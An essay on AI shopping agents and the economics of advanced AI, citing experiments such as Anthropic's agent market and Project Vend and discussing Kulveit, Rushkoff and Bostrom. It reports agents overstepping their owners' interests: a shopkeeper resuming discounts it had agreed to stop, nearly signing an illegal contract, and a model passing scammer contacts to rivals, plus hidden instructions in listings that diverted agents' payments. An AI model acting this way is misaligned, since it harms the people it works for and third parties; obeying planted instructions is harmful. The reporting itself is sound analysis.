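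Some businesses tried to cheat by inventing awards and customer reviews, claiming that rivals had given people food poisoning, or hiding fake instructions to the assistants in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell for almost none of this, but hidden instructions often got GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the cheating business. These models are all at least a year old. Newer ones may shop better, but businesses that cheat will have better AI too.

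### Nineteen ping-pong balls

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents traded its employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods. Nearly half of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

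One man's AI agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. This shows how well an agent can learn someone's taste from a short interview, but also that it needs information about what they already own.

People with stronger agents got better prices. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost people roughly an eighth of the price. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

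People didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but with so few people, even a real two-to-one preference for Opus would fail to show up convincingly more often than not. The fairness scores are better evidence, and they make sense, because someone who sells a bicycle for $38 doesn't know she might have got $65.

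Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices. If that is true more widely, people with more money could get better deals by paying for a better agent, and people with worse agents couldn't make up the difference with better instructions.

### The shopkeeper who wanted to be nice

AI agents can also make bad decisions for sellers. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss and gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned the discount, it agreed to stop, but it was giving discounts again within days.

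Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second attempt with newer models and better tools. The shop mostly stopped losing money. One of the most useful changes was making the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI "chief executive", and discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It was also ready to sign an onion contract that American law forbids, until a member of staff stepped in.

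Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them behave more like "a friend who just wants to be nice" than like a business. The shopkeeper worked for the shop's owners but tended to favour whoever was talking to it.

Other models have made the opposite mistake. In a simulated contest between AI shopkeepers, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave rivals the contact details of scammers when they asked it to recommend good suppliers. That may have helped its business, but few people would want to buy from it.

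The assistants in the simulated market let their customers down by making mistakes. Nobody in these experiments had designed an agent to work against its user, but real companies will often have a reason to build one that puts someone else's interests ahead of the user's.

### Whose agent is it?

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, compares AI agents that people bring to a shopping platform with agents that the platform lends them. A platform's agent may work better on its own site because it can use private data and tools, but it may also steer people towards whatever earns the platform most.

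Suppose one coat costs £100 and earns the platform £5, while another, no better, costs £110 and earns the platform £15. The woman's own agent should choose the cheaper coat, but the platform's agent has a reason to choose the more expensive one. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that a user can't see whether an agent found the best offer or had an incentive to promote sponsored products. Anthropic's fairness scores suggest that she wouldn't suspect she had got the worse deal.

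Bringing her own agent doesn't entirely solve the problem. Its maker might offer it free and earn money from advertising, as search engines do. Platforms can also shut it out. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users.

Agents could make markets much better at giving people what they want. Most companies can't exploit a customer's laziness or confusion if an agent reads every contract for her. An agent could start haggling over a summer cottage eighteen months ahead and keep going, because it costs so little to run. Horton and colleagues imagine an agent that announces its user has just searched for toothpaste, gives sellers a summary of his dental history and asks for bids within ten milliseconds.

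However, prices might not fall. Economists expected the internet to make shops charge similar prices for the same thing, but it mostly didn't. Shops could show agents one price and charge another at the checkout, or bundle products in ways that make them hard to compare. Agents can also get in each other's way. If every job-seeker's agent applies for 100 jobs instead of 5, employers have 20 times as many applications to read and no more jobs to offer.

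Shahidi and colleagues leave superintelligence out of their analysis. They also assume in their slides that people will still have wants and will use markets to satisfy some of them, even with transformative AI. Their work is a good guide to shopping over the next few years, but it can't show that markets would survive the arrival of superintelligence.

### Customers who aren't human

In February 2026 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that most economic models of life after AGI are irrelevant or misleading, because they rely on assumptions that advanced AI could break. One of these is that only humans consume. A company buys wool to make coats and sells them for a profit, but economists assume that some human eventually wears the coat or spends the profit. If AIs owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending could be consumption too.

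An employee told one of the agents in Project Deal that it could spend up to $5 on something for itself. It bought 19 ping-pong balls, which it called "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility". The purchase isn't much evidence that AIs have wants, since the agent was following an instruction and spending a human's money.

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2025), in *When AIs become consumers*, thinks some very rich people already hope for AI customers. He describes AIs that earn cryptocurrency by doing tasks for companies, then spend it on energy, memory and computing power, so the companies that sell these things no longer need human customers. His claims about what the rich intend are speculation, but the economy he describes could exist. He finds some hope in it, because people might then be free to share food and housing among themselves.

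Rushkoff's AIs may not be consumers in Kulveit's sense. An AI that buys memory to do its job better is like a tailor buying thread. It becomes a consumer only if it buys something for a purpose of its own, such as building observatories because it likes to look at stars. This affects how we should read the growth figures, because if AIs count as consumers, an economy could grow enormously and satisfy far more wants without satisfying any more human ones.

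### Who decided that she wanted it?

Kulveit also questions whether people's choices would still be their own. A five-year-old has preferences, but her parents can usually change them. They can force or trick her, but often they only need to point out what will happen or let her try something new. Kulveit thinks we might be in a similar position with AIs that understand the world far better than we do.

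Economists normally treat a purchase as evidence of what a person wants. If a woman pays £100 for a purple coat, they conclude that it was worth at least £100 to her. But suppose an AI made her want that coat, and could have made her equally keen on a green coat or a new hat. Her purchase then shows that the AI succeeded in influencing her, and we can't tell from it whether she is better off than she would have been with the hat.

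Human wants have never been fully independent, because they come partly from biology, parents, culture and advertisers. Parents who teach a child to like vegetables have changed her preferences and done her a favour. It matters who benefits from such a change, and whether the person would still approve of it if she knew how it had happened. An AI that showed a shopper new kinds of coats and let her decide would pass this test, but one that made her feel ugly in her old coat because a manufacturer was paying it would probably fail.

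One reader asked Kulveit which conclusions this overturns, since predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share don't seem to depend on it. That is a good objection for output, because factories can double every year whether or not anybody independently wants what they make. Kulveit's point is a much stronger challenge to claims that people would be better off, because economists usually base those claims on what people choose.

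His broader complaint is that an analysis resting on ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, holds in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The arithmetic is correct, but only if the assumptions are independent and the conclusion fails when any one of them is wrong. Few economic models fail that easily, though many do assume that human owners will keep their property and that AIs won't want any.

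Kulveit suggests that the law might have to protect human minds from some kinds of interference, much as it protects children. But he thinks we couldn't then start from the classical liberal assumption that adults know their own interests.

Another reader partly agreed, but said that liberal societies already have some paternalistic rules, particularly about addiction, and that people could remain free under such rules. Consumer law offers some support for this. European shoppers can return most things they buy online within 14 days for any reason. Quebec has banned most advertising to children under 13 since 1980, and children there still have favourite toys. A similar law could require a shopping agent to put its user first, as a solicitor must, and forbid it from taking money from sellers.

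Rules like these work best against influence that somebody can detect. An inspector can find a secret payment, but if an AI is far cleverer than she is, she might not be able to tell its helpful suggestions from its manipulative ones. The AI might also influence the voters and politicians who decide the rules. Protective laws could probably preserve a good deal of choice if humans or trustworthy AIs enforced them, but we would still need AIs that are on our side.

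### When nobody needs you to do anything

If the woman's agent is perfectly loyal and knows her taste better than she does, she has no practical reason to choose her own coat. Nick Bostrom explores this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024).

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of utopia. Having plenty of everything doesn't end the need for work, because somebody may still have to produce it. If machines do all the jobs, people still exercise to stay fit, study to learn, and shop to find clothes they like. He then supposes that technology can produce these results as well. A drug keeps people fit, a device puts knowledge directly into their brains, and an AI picks better clothes than they would. No human effort is then necessary for anything, and people can even alter their own minds so that they never get bored.

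This goes well beyond the abundance that most economists discuss, and each step needs technology nobody has built. It also removes only one kind of reason for doing things, so Vonnegut would have gone out to buy envelopes even if a machine could choose better ones.

Bostrom thinks life in such a world could still contain several kinds of value:

- **Pleasure.** People could feel far better than anyone does now.
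- **Experiences with some depth.** Their pleasure could come from beauty, understanding or love instead of being an empty buzz.
- **Activity for its own sake.** The woman could try on coats because she enjoys it.
- **Purposes that people invent.** A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but chooses rules that make it difficult. The woman and a friend could agree to find the best coat in town in one afternoon without help from an AI.
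- **Ties to other people and traditions.** Her sister might want a present that the woman chose herself. An AI can't satisfy that wish for her, however good its taste.

Ties to other people offer the best defence of buying and choosing, because they provide a practical reason for both that no one had to invent. Choosing is the part of giving that software threatens most, but a woman whose sister cares who chose her present would still have a reason to choose it herself. The sister might stop caring, though, if people could edit their own wishes or AIs could edit them.

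### People who already don't need to earn

We can't test Bostrom's world, but some people already have enough money to live without working. In a small, famous study from 1978, the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues interviewed 22 major lottery winners in Illinois. The study is often taken to show that winning the lottery doesn't make people happier. The winners rated their happiness at 4.0 out of 5, and 22 of their neighbours rated theirs at 3.8. The winners got slightly less pleasure than the neighbours from ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking to a friend.

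Better evidence, however, suggests that money still matters to people after they win a lot of it. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after their draws. They compared people who had the same chance of winning, so only luck decided who got the money. Those who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect wore off, though their day-to-day happiness and mental health improved less.

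Most winners don't stop working either. Related research on Swedish winners found that their annual earnings fell by only about 1 per cent of the prize, or £10,000 a year for someone who wins £1 million. In a survey of 117 American winners, about 85 per cent had kept working. Many prizes were too small to live on for ever, but some people want something from a job besides the wages.

Part of this may be other people's approval. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their days probably changed very little, since they had no job before or after, but nobody expects a pensioner to be looking for work. If nobody expected anyone to work, having no job might hurt much less than it does now.

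Other people still need things from lottery winners and pensioners. A bored lottery winner can go back to nursing, and a grandfather can collect his grandchildren from school when their parents are busy. In Bostrom's world, the nurse's patients would do better without her, and the parents would have time to collect the children themselves.
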